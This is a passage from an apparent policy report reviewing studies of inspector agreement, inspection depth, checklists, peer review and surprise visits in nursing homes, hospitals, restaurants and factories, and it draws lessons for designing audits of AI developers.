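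The Australian study tested a narrower kind of agreement, since it used only two independent raters and compared inspectors with others trained in the same state. The researchers' fieldwork inclined them to believe critics who saw serious inconsistency between states. So the 0.93 partly reflects shared training and local habits, which a new set of inspectors would not gain from a protocol. But Tennessee's teams also came from one department, so differences between states cannot explain why they agreed so little.

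A bigger difficulty is that the countries differed in almost everything at once. The United States had more rules, more protocols, larger teams, longer inspections, bigger homes and a greater interest in collecting evidence for litigation. Home size is the easiest difference to set aside, because the Australian raters agreed about equally well in large and small homes. Procedure clearly matters, because in an American test in 51 homes, teams using a newer, slightly more resident-centred procedure cited 50% more deficiencies than teams applying the same rules with the old procedure.

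Better evidence on the number of rules comes from within the United States. The Wisconsin project that compared state and federal teams also developed its own measure of care with only 11 criteria. Five pairs of professionals used it in nine homes, with an average reliability of 0.78. Its scores barely correlated with the number of official citations (0.12 across 65 homes), which fits the claim that citations were a poor guide to care. Since the 11 criteria were themselves a kind of protocol, this result favours a short list over a long one but doesn't support having no protocol.

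Some of the Australian agreement probably came from inspectors all checking to the same limited depth, a possibility Braithwaite and Braithwaite raise themselves. To check that residents kept control of their money, an inspector asked the person who managed the accounts how the system worked, looked at the documents, and asked residents and visitors about problems. Inspectors who stop there will tend to reach the same rating. If one team audited the accounts in full, it might find fraud that the other had missed, and its more accurate rating would reduce agreement. American inspectors watched staff hand out medicines and often found error rates of 10% or more, which the initial Australian visits reliably missed. Braithwaite and Braithwaite still blame the low American agreement mainly on ratings with no evidence behind them.

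### Short checklists can fail too

Inspectors can disagree widely even when a protocol has few rules. Çetin and Danış (2026), in *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits*, gave three emergency physicians a ten-item checklist and the same records for 117 patients with urinary catheters. Nine items were valid reasons for a catheter, and the tenth was "no valid indication". The physicians worked separately, with written descriptions of the items but no joint training. One would have reported that 0.9% of the catheters were inappropriate, another 8.5%, and the third 25.6%.

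Much of the spread came from one item, neurogenic bladder, a loss of bladder control caused by nerve damage. One physician ticked it for 44 patients, another for six and the third for none. The form gave stroke as an example of a cause, and stroke was the most common diagnosis in the group. The first physician apparently treated a neurological diagnosis as sufficient, while the other two wanted evidence that the bladder itself was affected. When Çetin and Danış replaced the first physician's answers on this item with the senior physician's, the gap between the highest and lowest rates fell from 30-fold to 6-fold. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, and the replacement was bound to bring those two physicians closer together. The analysis therefore shows where the physicians disagreed, but not that training would remove the disagreement.

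High agreement on the items of a protocol does not guarantee agreement on the verdict. The other two physicians each matched the senior physician on more than 91% of the individual items. But a catheter counted as inappropriate only if a physician rejected all nine reasons for it, so a generous reading of a single item could make the catheter count as appropriate.

In *Inter-rater reliability and validity of good pharmacy practices measures*, Sekayombya, Nahamya and colleagues (2019) sent three pharmacy inspectors together to each of eight public health centres in Uganda: one based in a district, one from the central authority, and a senior inspector whose answers served as the reference. All three scored 67 measures. The senior inspector chose the patients, medicines and records in advance, so the other two could not disagree merely because they had looked at different ones. This design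 measures agreement separately from accuracy, at least as far as one expert's view can stand in for the truth.

On the median measure, the district and central inspectors agreed with each other in 71% of centres, and they matched the senior inspector 69% of the time. These percentages are not corrected for chance, so they somewhat overstate agreement. Median agreement and accuracy were between 73% and 78% for measures that an inspector could settle by observation, and between 50% and 56% for those that needed personal judgment.

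Central and district inspectors had the same median accuracy across the 67 measures, but central inspectors reached the same certification decision as the senior inspector at all eight centres, while district inspectors did so at only three. A centre had to pass all ten critical measures to be certified. District inspectors wrongly certified four centres, in each case by passing the centre on one critical measure it should have failed. Sekayombya and colleagues suspect that the district inspectors were lenient because they knew how little money the centres had to fix anything. The senior inspector came from the central authority, so the central inspectors may have agreed with him partly because they shared his habits.

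Broad categories make it harder to decide where to file a finding. In 2013 and 2014, England's hospital regulator, the Care Quality Commission, replaced a detailed checklist with expert judgment within five broad domains: safety, effectiveness, caring, responsiveness and leadership. In *Are inspectors' assessments reliable?*, Boyd, Addicott and colleagues (2016) asked 286 members of the commission's inspection teams to read ten short extracts from inspection reports, assign each to a domain and rate it on a four-point scale. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle many raters.

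| | One inspector | Group of five |
|---|---|---|
| Rating, from inadequate to outstanding | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Domain | 0.34 | 0.55 |

Inspectors largely agreed on how good the care was but not on which domain a problem belonged to. A lack of translators for patients who speak little English, for example, makes a hospital's assessments less safe and the hospital less responsive to patients' needs. Merging three of the domains raised the groups' alpha from 0.55 to 0.72, but with only ten extracts the increase could have been due to chance.

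Boyd and colleagues simulated the groups by majority vote, so the improvement in the table came from pooling separate opinions, without discussion. Longer experience did not reliably improve agreement, and on some extracts the more experienced inspectors disagreed more. The extracts supplied the evidence in this exercise, but on a real visit two teams might also collect different facts.

### Rewriting the form or training the inspectors

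*Evaluating instruments for regulation of health care in the Netherlands* (Tuijn, Robben and colleagues, 2011) compared a lightly structured form with a highly structured one, both of which the Dutch health inspectorate has tried on its visits. With the light form, the topics varied widely from visit to visit, and inspectors did not always raise warning signs that were already in the data. Structure can therefore standardize the topics inspectors discuss, but the meaning of their ratings varied under both forms.

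The form for nursing homes shows why. For pressure ulcers, it listed eight possible weaknesses, such as missing records or poor staff training. Ticking any one of them could lead to a rating of "slight risk", so the same rating could have at least eight meanings. Inspectors also didn't have to tick the weaknesses.

In *Experimental studies to improve the reliability and validity of regulatory judgments*, Tuijn, van den Bergh and colleagues (2014) tested a revised form that made the ticks compulsory and phrased the items as good practice instead of weaknesses. They randomly assigned 25 inspectors to the old or the new form. The 24 who completed the exercise each rated 16 written cases, half about pressure ulcers and half about the professionalism of staff.

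Four weeks later, 15 of the inspectors attended an optional consensus meeting. For each topic, they had half an hour to arrange four cases from least to most risky. They could move a case only if everyone agreed, so they had to explain their reasoning. Some inspectors turned out never to give the rating "no risk", and others withheld "very high risk" to stay on good terms with an institution. Some treated a visit as a snapshot, while others saw it as one moment in a longer development. Rewording the form would not have revealed these habits. After the meeting, the 15 inspectors used the old form to rate a new set of similar cases.

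| | Pressure ulcers: reliability | Pressure ulcers: average gap from reference | Professionalism: reliability | Professionalism: average gap from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old form | 0.35 | −0.06 | 0.47 | −0.26 |
| New form | 0.40 | +0.43 | 0.48 | +0.77 |
| Old form, after the meeting | 0.54 | +0.37 | 0.59 | +0.85 |

The new form barely changed reliability, and consistent differences between inspectors grew. The meeting improved reliability more than the form did. It also strengthened the correlation between the inspectors' ratings and a reference set by the inspectorate's experts, from 0.34 to 0.48 for professionalism.

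The gaps in the table deserve more attention than the paper gives them. They are measured in points on a four-point scale, and a plus sign means the inspectors were harsher than the reference. After the meeting, the inspectors ranked the cases more accurately but rated professionalism almost a full point too harshly on average. In the earlier formula for error, the variance between inspectors fell from 0.07 to 0.03, while the squared bias rose from 0.07 to 0.72. Tuijn's *The quality of regulatory judgments of health care inspectors* found that Dutch inspectors had previously tended to be too lenient. Discussion can lead a group to agree on the wrong rating, although the meeting may not have caused the whole shift here. Attendance was voluntary, and some of those present may have used the new form a month earlier, which had a similar effect.

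King County, which includes Seattle, ran a stronger test of joint practice in real kitchens by randomly assigning half of its food inspectors to a peer-review programme for more than four months. Pairs of inspectors visited a restaurant together, scored it separately and then discussed their differences (Ho, 2017, *Does Peer Review Work?*). The results were used in weekly sessions to write guidance on the items that caused the most trouble.

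Ho and Elias (2019) report in *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* that the pairs, looking at identical conditions, cited major items differently in 60% of inspections even when they agreed on the food risks. As in the English hospitals and the American nursing homes, people who saw the same problem recorded it differently. The pairs may still have agreed on most individual items. If an inspection counts as a disagreement whenever the pair differ on any major item, a pair who agree 95% of the time on each of 18 items would disagree in 60% of inspections (1 − 0.95¹⁸).

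The main results come from more than 28,000 inspections that the two groups carried out independently, so they do not depend on a colleague watching. Inspectors in the programme recorded 17% to 19% more violations than the control group, and variation between inspectors appeared to fall. Agreement and detection therefore seem to have improved together, and neither account mentions longer visits. Some of the extra violations may be borderline items that inspectors had learned to write down rather than additional real hazards. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the discussions from that of the written guidance they produced. The county has since made peer review routine.

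### When a finding has consequences

King County then began to display a rating at each restaurant. Peer review had reduced the differences between inspectors without removing them, so the designers built the rating to tolerate disagreement. It averages critical violations over four routine inspections, because further inspections added little to the prediction. It also ranks each restaurant against others in the same postal area. Each inspector mostly covers particular areas, so a strict one tends to lower the scores of neighboring restaurants together, which affects their ranking less. Elected officials found the local ranking contentious.

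The county introduced the ratings in phases and hired a separate team to observe food handling without reporting to the restaurants. After 18 months, Ho and Elias, who led the project, found no appreciable effect on foodborne illness, hospital admissions or the risks the separate team observed. But the county's own inspectors were citing fewer critical violations, and Ho and Elias concluded that the ratings had made them more reluctant to record violations. These results were early, but they suggest that consequences can make all inspectors more lenient, a shared bias that would not show up in agreement statistics.

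### Which features of a protocol help

Joint practice, in which inspectors score the same site or case separately, compare their answers and write down how to treat the items on which they differed, has the best evidence. The King County trial and the Dutch meeting both support it. So does earlier Ugandan work cited by Sekayombya and colleagues, in which the share of similar measures with agreement below 50% fell from 29% to 4% after training. Positive wording and compulsory boxes had little effect in the one randomised test of them, though that test involved only 24 inspectors and a form they had not practised using.

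The case for a short list is weaker, because no study here varied the number of rules while holding everything else fixed. It is still reasonable, since American inspectors were observed ticking rules they had not read. A shorter list would help mainly by making it possible to require evidence for every rating, including passes. A 400-item AI audit protocol without that requirement would probably produce many confident passes unsupported by evidence.

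Each item also needs a stated threshold and place for borderline findings, as the catheter study and the English domains show. Restricting a protocol to what inspectors can count would raise agreement, but it would leave out much of what matters. The Australian inspectors had a better method for some of what would be left out. Braithwaite and Braithwaite point out that two teams can agree on whether residents like their food, even though they will never agree on what good food is. An auditor judging a developer's safety culture could similarly ask how many engineers have reported a concern and what happened to each report. Two auditors could then agree on the answers if both spoke to enough engineers.

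## Do longer and deeper inspections find more harm?

A second inspection of the same place usually finds problems that the first one missed. Greater depth may not be the reason, because the second team tends to differ from the first in training, employer and purpose as well as in how hard it searches. The studies below compared different teams, forms, schedules and degrees of familiarity with the site. None of them changed only the amount of time the same inspectors had, so any conclusions about depth are partly inference.

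### Going back to the same nursing homes

State inspectors visit every American nursing home that receives federal money at least once every 15 months. Federal inspectors then do their own inspection of a small share of these homes, typically about a month later. When they cite a problem that the state team did not, they must decide whether the state team should have cited it given the evidence it had. For example, a problem involving a resident who moved in after the state team left does not count as a miss.

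The main analysis of these visits is *Nursing Homes* (2010), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress. It covers 1,139 re-inspections from fiscal 2002 to 2008. In about 14% of them, the federal team found that the state team had missed at least one serious deficiency, meaning one that had harmed a resident or created a risk of death or serious injury. In 69%, it found that the state team had missed at least one lesser deficiency, meaning one with the potential for more than minimal harm.

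| Fiscal year | Re-inspections that found a missed serious deficiency | Re-inspections that found a missed lesser deficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 13.8% | 55.0% |
| 2003 | 17.5% | 66.3% |
| 2004 | 11.1% | 66.0% |
| 2005 | 14.3% | 76.4% |
| 2006 | 15.3% | 72.0% |
| 2007 | 14.7% | 73.5% |
| 2008 | 12.3% | 74.8% |

GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2008) describes one of the missed serious cases. A resident had lost 11% of their body weight in six months, but the home had not assessed their nutrition afterward and the doctor did not know about the weight loss. The state team had this resident in its sample and could have seen the same records.

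The serious misses show no clear trend. The less serious ones became more common, but this may partly reflect a change in the rules. From fiscal 2003, federal teams had to include at least half of the residents the state team had sampled, which made it easier to show that the state team had missed something. Only 13% of re-inspections met that condition in 2002, compared with about 78% over the next five years.

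These percentages are shares of re-inspections, so they do not give a detection rate. State inspectors cited about one home in five for a serious deficiency in fiscal 2007, which suggests that they missed more than a small share of serious deficiencies. Combining the two figures gives only a rough estimate, because the re-inspected homes were not a random sample. Some regional offices chose them partly by how common pressure sores were. Figures for single states are even less reliable. South Dakota had the highest rate of missed serious deficiencies, 36%, but that was five of 14 re-inspections.

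The miss rate also falls sharply when it counts only problems that federal inspectors judged the state should have cited. GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2005) reports that 28% of re-inspections between March 2002 and December 2004 found serious deficiencies that the state had not identified. In the later series, the rate of confirmed misses was about 14% for roughly the same period. So perhaps half of the apparent misses were problems that arose or worsened after the state's visit, or that the state team could not reasonably have cited.

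### Were the federal teams more thorough?

In fiscal 2007, the average federal team spent about 2% more inspector-days on site than the average state team, 12.9 versus 12.6 by GAO's count. The federal team had 3.0 inspectors on site for 4.3 days, and the state team had 3.4 inspectors for 3.7 days. The extra time therefore explains little of what the federal teams found.

Even two equally good teams miss different things, as in the earlier model of two auditors. If a home has ten lesser deficiencies and each team finds half of them, the second team finds an average of 2.5 that the first missed. The actual average for fiscal 2002 to 2007 was also 2.5. That match is a coincidence of the numbers chosen here, but the example shows that GAO's figures could have arisen even if federal teams searched no harder or better than state teams. The figures count the deficiencies that state teams missed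 but leave out any that federal teams missed.

The federal inspectors also had a different employer from the state inspectors and were there to check the state's work. They then decided whether their own extra findings counted as state misses. GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2009) draws on questionnaires from 2,340 state inspectors and 50 directors of state agencies. Directors from seven states said that pressure from the industry or legislators may have compromised inspections. In five states, 40% of inspectors reported that their agency had a practice of not citing certain deficiencies, a problem that longer visits would not fix.

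Skill probably mattered too. Federal inspectors sometimes accompany state teams and rate their work. They rated 7.7% of teams below satisfactory at investigating and 9.2% below satisfactory at deciding whether the evidence amounted to a deficiency. Of the nine states with the most missed serious deficiencies, six did worse than the national average on both measures. But in South Dakota and Wyoming, where a third of re-inspections had found a missed serious deficiency by 2007, no team was rated below satisfactory on either. GAO points out that state teams may work more carefully when a federal inspector is watching.

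The directors had their own explanations. These are the shares who said that a factor contributed to missed or understated deficiencies at least sometimes:

| Factor | Directors |
|---|---|
| Inexperienced inspectors | 64% |
| Too little time for a thorough inspection | 46% |
| Confusion about what counts as "actual harm" | 44% |
| Too few staff for a thorough inspection | 42% |
| Weaknesses in the inspection method | 36% |

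Inspectors also complained about the written guidance, which was more than 50 pages long for each of two standards. In the states with the most missed serious deficiencies, 24% of inspector posts were unfilled and 38% of inspectors had under two years' experience. In the states with the fewest, the figures were 12% and 25%. Shortage of time is therefore a plausible cause, but the only evidence for it is opinions and a comparison of 19 states that differ in other ways.

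Two other comparisons come closer to testing depth. In 1998, GAO sent registered nurses into homes alongside the state inspectors. The nurses used a stricter method and sampled more cases. They found cases of weight loss, dehydration, pressure sores and incontinence that the homes had not treated properly and that the state inspectors had missed or undercounted. Both teams were there at the same time, so changes in the homes can't explain the difference. However, the nurses were looking specifically for poor care, so their focus may have helped as much as the larger sample.

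The second comparison involves a new inspection method that combines depth with a tighter protocol. Inspectors draw a larger sample of residents, interview them and their families from a script on a tablet computer, and then investigate whatever looks worse than national benchmarks. Of the eight directors who had begun to use the method, five said it took longer. All eight expected it to make inspections more consistent, but only three expected it to reduce missed deficiencies. An independent evaluation found that inspectors using the method cited more deficiencies, including more cases of actual harm, but did not find that inspections had become more accurate. GAO adds that both the new method and the old one seemed to understate how widespread some problems were.

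### A checklist that changed nothing

If inspectors miss problems because they forget to look for them, a checklist would be cheaper than a longer visit. Much of the reputation of checklists comes from surgery, where complications at eight hospitals fell from 11% to 7% after the hospitals introduced one. But those hospitals had volunteered, and their staff also received training and data on their own failures, so the checklist itself may have caused little of the improvement.

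*Do Checklists Make a Difference?*, by Ho, Sherman and Wyman, uses a change to King County's restaurant inspection form to study the effect of a checklist alone. Until 2005, inspectors wrote down violations from memory. The new form made them mark every critical item as "in" or "out" of compliance, but they still recorded non-critical items from memory. The county rewrote much of its health code at the same time, so the study covers only the 15 items whose meaning had not changed. It follows 37 inspectors through more than 95,000 inspections between 2001 and 2009. If the checklist worked as a reminder, citations of critical items should have risen relative to non-critical ones.

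| Type of item | Cited before | Cited after |
|---|---|---|
| Critical, moved to the checklist | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Non-critical, still recorded from memory | 4.4% | 4.2% |
| Staff food-safety training, moved to the checklist and upgraded to critical | 7.5% | 11.0% |

The checklist had no detectable effect on how often inspectors cited an item. It also didn't reduce the differences between inspectors, the effect people most expect from a protocol. The only clear increase was in citations of the training item, which the county had also reclassified as critical and moved near the top of the form. Ho and colleagues attribute the increase to the item's new prominence, though one item is weak evidence.

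The county's inspectors had been missing violations. They cited hand-washing violations in 3% of inspections, while inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) saw them in 76% of visits. The two groups did not inspect the same restaurants on the same days, but that is unlikely to explain a 25-fold gap.

The checklist probably failed because an inspector can mark hand-washing as "in" without watching anyone wash their hands, much as American nursing-home inspectors passed homes on rules they had not read. A protocol is more likely to improve detection if it specifies how to check each item as well as what to check, such as by having the inspector watch the kitchen for 20 minutes and count how often staff wash their hands. An AI audit protocol could likewise require the auditor to pull a set number of logs at random, instead of asking whether the developer monitors its models.

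Evidence from Florida points the other way. The state gave restaurant inspectors a handheld device that reminded them of about 1,000 possible violations. Jin and Lee found in *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance* that inspectors who used it detected 11% more violations. The two results may be compatible. Judging by its standard error, the King County estimate is consistent with a rise of up to about 14% in the odds of a citation, so it rules out a large effect but not one the size of Florida's. Both figures are smaller than the increase that peer review produced in King County.

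### More visits or better-aimed ones?

An agency with money for more inspection can also spend it on extra visits. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to double the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of industrial plants. The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random instead of choosing which plants to visit. The sample was 960 plants, according to a summary of the same title by the research network J-PAL.

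Duflo and colleagues reported in the working paper that plants in the programme were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected, and more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking pollution standards. But the regulator was no more likely to identify extreme polluters, whose emissions were five times the limit, and the plants' compliance improved only slightly. Judging the programme by its citations would therefore greatly overstate its effectiveness.

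The explanation is where the regulator normally sends its inspectors. When it chose which plants to visit, it inspected half of them less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. A random visit was therefore likely to go to a plant that the regulator had good reason to skip. Duflo and colleagues modelled the regulator's behaviour and simulated other policies. In the simulations, inspections that the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator had poor information about the plants. The model suggests that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

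This is the best evidence here for discretion, but the threefold advantage comes from the model and not directly from the experiment. The experiment also varied which plants were visited, not how much freedom inspectors had inside them. The equivalent choice for an AI auditor would be which of a developer's models, teams or internal deployments to examine. The regulator could choose well because it had a rough idea of who the worst polluters were. An auditor new to a company has no such knowledge, and her choices might be little better than random until she acquires it.

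A regulator that visits only suspects never learns about polluters it does not suspect, a problem the simulation leaves out. A few random visits could correct its list of suspects, even if each one finds less on average than a visit to a suspect.

### Inspectors who know the site

Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, found signs that sending the same inspector back to a site each time can backfire, even if knowing the site helps inspectors decide where to look. They studied how well the results of FDA inspections at medical device factories predicted later product recalls. The data covered 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls at 2,244 plants over seven years, according to *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), a release from INFORMS, the journal's publisher.

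The result of an investigator's first visit to a plant predicted recalls well, but results became unreliable as the same investigator kept returning. The risk of a recall also rose, whatever the investigator had found. It was 21% higher after the same investigator's second visit than after the first, and 57% higher after the third. Siemsen suggests that managers and investigators grow familiar with each other, which lets the plant relax its standards.

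The 57% figure is much less certain than the 21%, because the data include 1,285 second visits but only 171 third ones. The FDA also did not assign investigators at random. If it tended to send the same person back to plants it was already worried about, recalls would rise with repeat visits even if familiarity did no harm. That would not so easily explain why the findings stopped predicting recalls, so that result is stronger evidence that familiarity does harm. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2014) found a similar pattern in Florida, where inspectors new to a restaurant reported more violations than returning inspectors.

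INFORMS estimates that rotating investigators would prevent about 100 recalls a year for an extra $800,000 in travel. That is about $8,000 per recall prevented, which would be cheap if investigators' familiarity with the sites they inspect causes those recalls.

These results are consistent with the views of the nursing-home directors who blamed inexperience, because the directors meant inspectors who were new to the job, while the FDA study concerns investigators who had become used to a particular plant. Ideally, an inspector would have long experience of inspection but little of the site. This is hard to achieve when AI auditors work inside a developer for months or years, because the long access that lets them investigate more deeply also lets them get used to the place. Periodically replacing some of the team would be a reasonable precaution, though each replacement would lose knowledge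 of where to look.

### Do more findings mean more harm found?

Most of the studies above count violations, which are a poor measure of harm. Ball argues in Today's Medical Developments, a trade publication, that the number of violations cannot show whether a plant is getting better or worse, since a fall may mean cleaner operations or a complacent inspector. He prefers recalls because they are hard to manipulate. A recall still requires somebody to notice the fault and act on it, but the inspector does not control recalls.

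According to a summary from the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, several studies found that restaurants linked to outbreaks of foodborne illness were more likely to have past violations in areas such as hygiene, hand-washing and cross-contamination. Inspectors therefore seem to notice real problems in these kitchens.

A link like this can still be a weak guide to whether any one restaurant will have an outbreak. A hypothetical county has 10,000 restaurants, 20 of which will have an outbreak this year. Of those 20, 60% have a serious past violation, compared with 30% of the others. About 3,006 restaurants then have such a violation, and 12 of them will have an outbreak. Their risk is 0.4%, about three and a half times the risk of a restaurant with no such violation, but 2,994 of them will not have an outbreak. The other eight restaurants that will have an outbreak have no serious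 past violation.

Studies disagree on whether better inspection prevents illness. Jin and Lee found that Florida's handheld device was associated with fewer restaurant outbreaks as well as more violations. According to the Minnesota summary, New York City's posting of inspection grades was associated with less illness, but King County's restaurant ratings had no appreciable effect on it. The New York and Florida results are correlations, and other changes over the same years could have produced them. King County's phased introduction allows a stronger comparison, but the first 18 months may have been too short to show a change in outbreaks, which are rare.

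One difficulty is that inspection forms do not rank violations well by danger. Ho and colleagues note that the FDA puts sewage backing up into a kitchen in its lowest category, "good retail practices", although it would justify closing the restaurant at once. A missing menu warning about raw or undercooked food belongs to a higher category, yet none of the references the FDA cites shows that such warnings protect anyone. The evidence is also mixed for training every food worker, the item that King County's inspectors began to cite more often. None of the six other large metropolitan areas that require this training treats it as critical. Ho and colleagues suspect that the new form drew inspectors' attention to training, so that they found more violations but spent their time less well.

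## What changes when the inspected organisation expects the inspection?

Real organisations react to being inspected, whereas in the earlier example of two auditors and 50 harms, the harms did not change while the auditors searched. A restaurant that expects the health inspector on Tuesday can scrub the kitchen on Monday, and a nursing home that knows which charts inspectors read can make those charts look good.

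*Anticipation* can mean knowing when an audit will come, knowing what the auditor will check, or both. A restaurant can look up the health code but usually doesn't know the date of its next inspection, while a student knows the date of an exam but not the questions. A Danish hospital awaiting accreditation normally knows months ahead both when the audit will come and what it will check.

A shared protocol lets an organisation predict what inspectors will check, but not when they will come. A regulator can send inspectors on a secret date with the same checklist, so surprise timing need not reduce agreement between them. Keeping the content a surprise is harder under a shared protocol, because the easiest way to make auditors agree is to have them check the same known items every time.

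### Publishing or hiding the list

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) uses the example of drivers and speed limits to examine whether teachers should tell students what will be on a test. The police cannot watch every road. If they announce which roads they will watch, drivers slow down there and speed elsewhere. If they keep the locations secret, drivers slow down everywhere if the expected fine is high enough to deter them. Otherwise, they speed on every road.

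The same reasoning applies to an audit. Suppose a developer has 100 safety items that all need fixing. The auditor will check 20 of them, and every failure she finds costs the developer 10. The developer fixes an item only if the fix costs less than the penalty it expects for leaving it unfixed.

If the company has seen the list, it expects a penalty of 10 on each of the 20 listed items and nothing on the other 80. If the list is secret, every item has a 20% chance of being on it, so the expected penalty for each is 0.2 × 10 = 2.

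| Cost of one fix | Items fixed if the list is hidden | Items fixed if the list is published |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 |

Hiding the list is better when a fix costs less than 2, and publishing it is better when a fix costs between 2 and 10. Lazear concludes that incentives should be concentrated on people for whom acting is difficult. Students who find learning hard should therefore know exactly what the test requires.

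Most companies would have both cheap and expensive fixes. If 60 of the 100 items cost 1 to fix and the rest cost 3, hiding the list gets 60 fixed, while publishing it still gets only 20. In this example, hiding the list gets more items fixed whenever more than a fifth of them are cheap to fix.

The auditor could also take a middle course and announce a pool of 50 items from which she will draw her 20. Each item in the pool then has a 40% chance of selection and an expected penalty of 4. If each fix costs 3, the company fixes all 50, and it would fix every item in a pool of up to 66. Raising the penalty above 15 would get all 100 items fixed even if the list were completely hidden.

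The audit results can be very misleading about this. With a published list and a fix that costs 3, the auditor finds no failures, and so would any other auditor using the list, although 80 items are still broken. With a hidden list, nothing gets fixed and every item she checks fails. A second auditor who drew her own 20 items at random would also find only failures, but on average the two samples would share only 4 items, an overlap of 11%. The auditors therefore agree more when they miss every broken item than when they correctly conclude that the company is in a bad way.

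The example assumes that items are equally harmful, that the company decides rationally, that an auditor who checks a broken item always notices the fault, and that the company can't fake a fix. The last is the assumption that nursing homes most clearly violate.

### Paper compliance

American nursing-home managers told Braithwaite and Braithwaite that they liked protocols: "Give us the rules and we'll play the game." Managers showed the researchers how they built a paper trail to match whatever inspectors were instructed to look at. One explained, "You can fool most inspectors on most standards with paper compliance."

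If a protocol has inspectors tick a box for every resident who takes part in an activity, the home's managers can raise the score by wheeling sleeping residents into the room, which makes the activity worse for anyone awake. If the protocol requires food to leave the kitchen at a certain temperature, the home can produce extensive temperature records whether or not anyone likes the food.

*Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) calls this ritualism, meaning that people accept the official means of reaching a goal but lose all interest in the goal. When an earlier round of enforcement required staff at one American home to put goals into residents' care plans, they wrote goals that were easy to meet, such as having a resident smoke in his room only three days a week. The same home had blank medication sheets that a doctor and a pharmacist had already signed.

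Paper compliance can make inspectors agree, because two inspectors who read the same well-kept chart will give the same rating. They start to disagree when one of them checks more than the chart, like the New York inspector who went to watch a patient's treatment. Braithwaite and Braithwaite remark that validity then becomes the main source of unreliability.

A pilot study would probably not have revealed this. During a pilot, the homes have little reason to game the protocol, so the count of residents at activities may track the quality of the programme quite well. Once the count affects their results, managers learn to produce it. A protocol that does well in its pilot can therefore lose validity once it is in use, and nobody will notice unless they check it again against a better measure.

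Adding fakery to the earlier example shows where depth helps. Suppose a real fix costs 3, and false paperwork that satisfies a quick check costs 0.5. With a published list, the company fakes all 20 items and fixes none. Hiding the list doesn't help, because 0.5 is still less than the expected penalty of 2, so the company fakes all 100. Now suppose the auditor looks behind the paperwork on a share *q* of the items she checks, and always catches a fake when she does. With a published list:

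expected cost of faking = 0.5 + 10*q*

This exceeds the cost of a real fix once *q* is above 25%. She doesn't have to investigate everything in depth, as long as the company can't tell which quarter of it she will investigate.

Braithwaite and Braithwaite favoured having no detailed protocol. They argue that Australian managers, whose inspectors worked without one, had to work on the outcomes those inspectors cared about. The inspectors still agreed well with one another. Their argument rests on fieldwork rather than a count of how often homes in each country faked compliance.

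Inspectors with discretion can become predictable too. Jin and Lee give two reasons for the 27% gap between new and returning inspectors in Florida: inspectors pay more attention on their first visit, and restaurants learn what each inspector is strict about and fix that. After a few visits, an inspector's habits may be nearly as easy to prepare for as a checklist. Inspections would then have the drawbacks of both discretion and checklists, because inspectors would disagree with each other and each would be easy to satisfy.

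### A randomised trial of surprise visits

Timing is easier to study than content, because a regulator can vary the notice and keep the rest of the inspection the same. Danish hospitals had accreditation visits every three years on known dates, with a further visit about halfway through, and doctors complained that preparing for them took time away from patients. The national accreditation institute wanted to know whether surprise visits would be better.

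For *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (2017), Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues invited all 30 of the country's public hospitals to join a trial, and 23 agreed. They randomly assigned 12 to surprise visits and 11 to announced ones. Nine experienced inspectors made all the visits in pairs of one doctor and one nurse, using the same inspection tool. Each pair spent two days on the wards and met the managers on the third.

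To create the surprise, the researchers gave every hospital a date for the management meeting, so all the hospitals assumed that the inspectors would arrive two days before it. The inspectors did so at the 11 announced hospitals but arrived about three months early at the other 12.

The inspectors scored up to 113 indicators in each department they visited, most of them about whether staff followed the hospital's own guidelines. This produced 16,202 usable scores, about 700 per hospital.

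| | Surprise visits | Announced visits |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 12 | 11 |
| Scores | 8,519 | 7,683 |
| Scored as consistently implemented | 96.0% | 96.5% |

Compliance was 0.6 percentage points lower on surprise visits than on announced ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 2.5 points lower to 1.3 points higher). Every hospital fully met two of the eight standards critical to patient safety, and compliance with the other six did not differ significantly between the two types of visit.

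This is the only randomised comparison of its kind here, and the design is clever, but the results went only to the hospitals and could not affect their accreditation. In Lazear's terms, the penalty for failure was close to zero, so the managers had little reason to prepare even when they knew the date. Ehlers and colleagues concede that managers in the announced group may have decided to do nothing, in which case the trial compared two groups of unprepared hospitals. The researchers had heard rumours of such a strategy but could not confirm them.

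The high scores are also hard to interpret. A pass rate of 96% on surprise visits could mean that Danish hospitals follow their guidelines every day. It could also mean that the indicators were easy to satisfy, or that two inspectors can't see much in two days and would miss faults whether or not the hospital expected them.

The trial's precision needs some care as well. Scores from the same hospital tend to resemble one another, so 700 scores from one hospital carry less information than 700 from different hospitals. Researchers measure this resemblance with an intra-cluster correlation, which is 0 when scores from the same hospital are no more alike than any others. Ehlers and colleagues assumed 0.01 when they planned the trial, and afterwards found 0.11. With *m* scores per hospital and a correlation of *r*, the standard correction is:

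effective number of scores = total scores / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

At 0.01, the 16,202 scores are worth about 2,000 independent ones. At 0.11, they are worth about 200.

The researchers designed the trial to detect a gap of 5 percentage points, and the published interval excludes a gap that large. But the formula would give an interval that narrow only if the correlation were about 0.01. With the reported correlation of 0.11, the interval would run from roughly 6 points lower to 5 points higher, so a 5-point gap would still be possible. The published interval may well be right, because Ehlers and colleagues calculated it by repeatedly resampling whole hospitals, which accounts for clustering directly. Some methods for pass-or-fail data also produce larger correlations than this formula is meant for, and they don't explain which method gave 0.11. However, they had only 23 hospitals to resample,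 and 22 of the 100 attempts failed to produce an estimate. A 5-point gap looks unlikely, but less so than the interval alone would imply.

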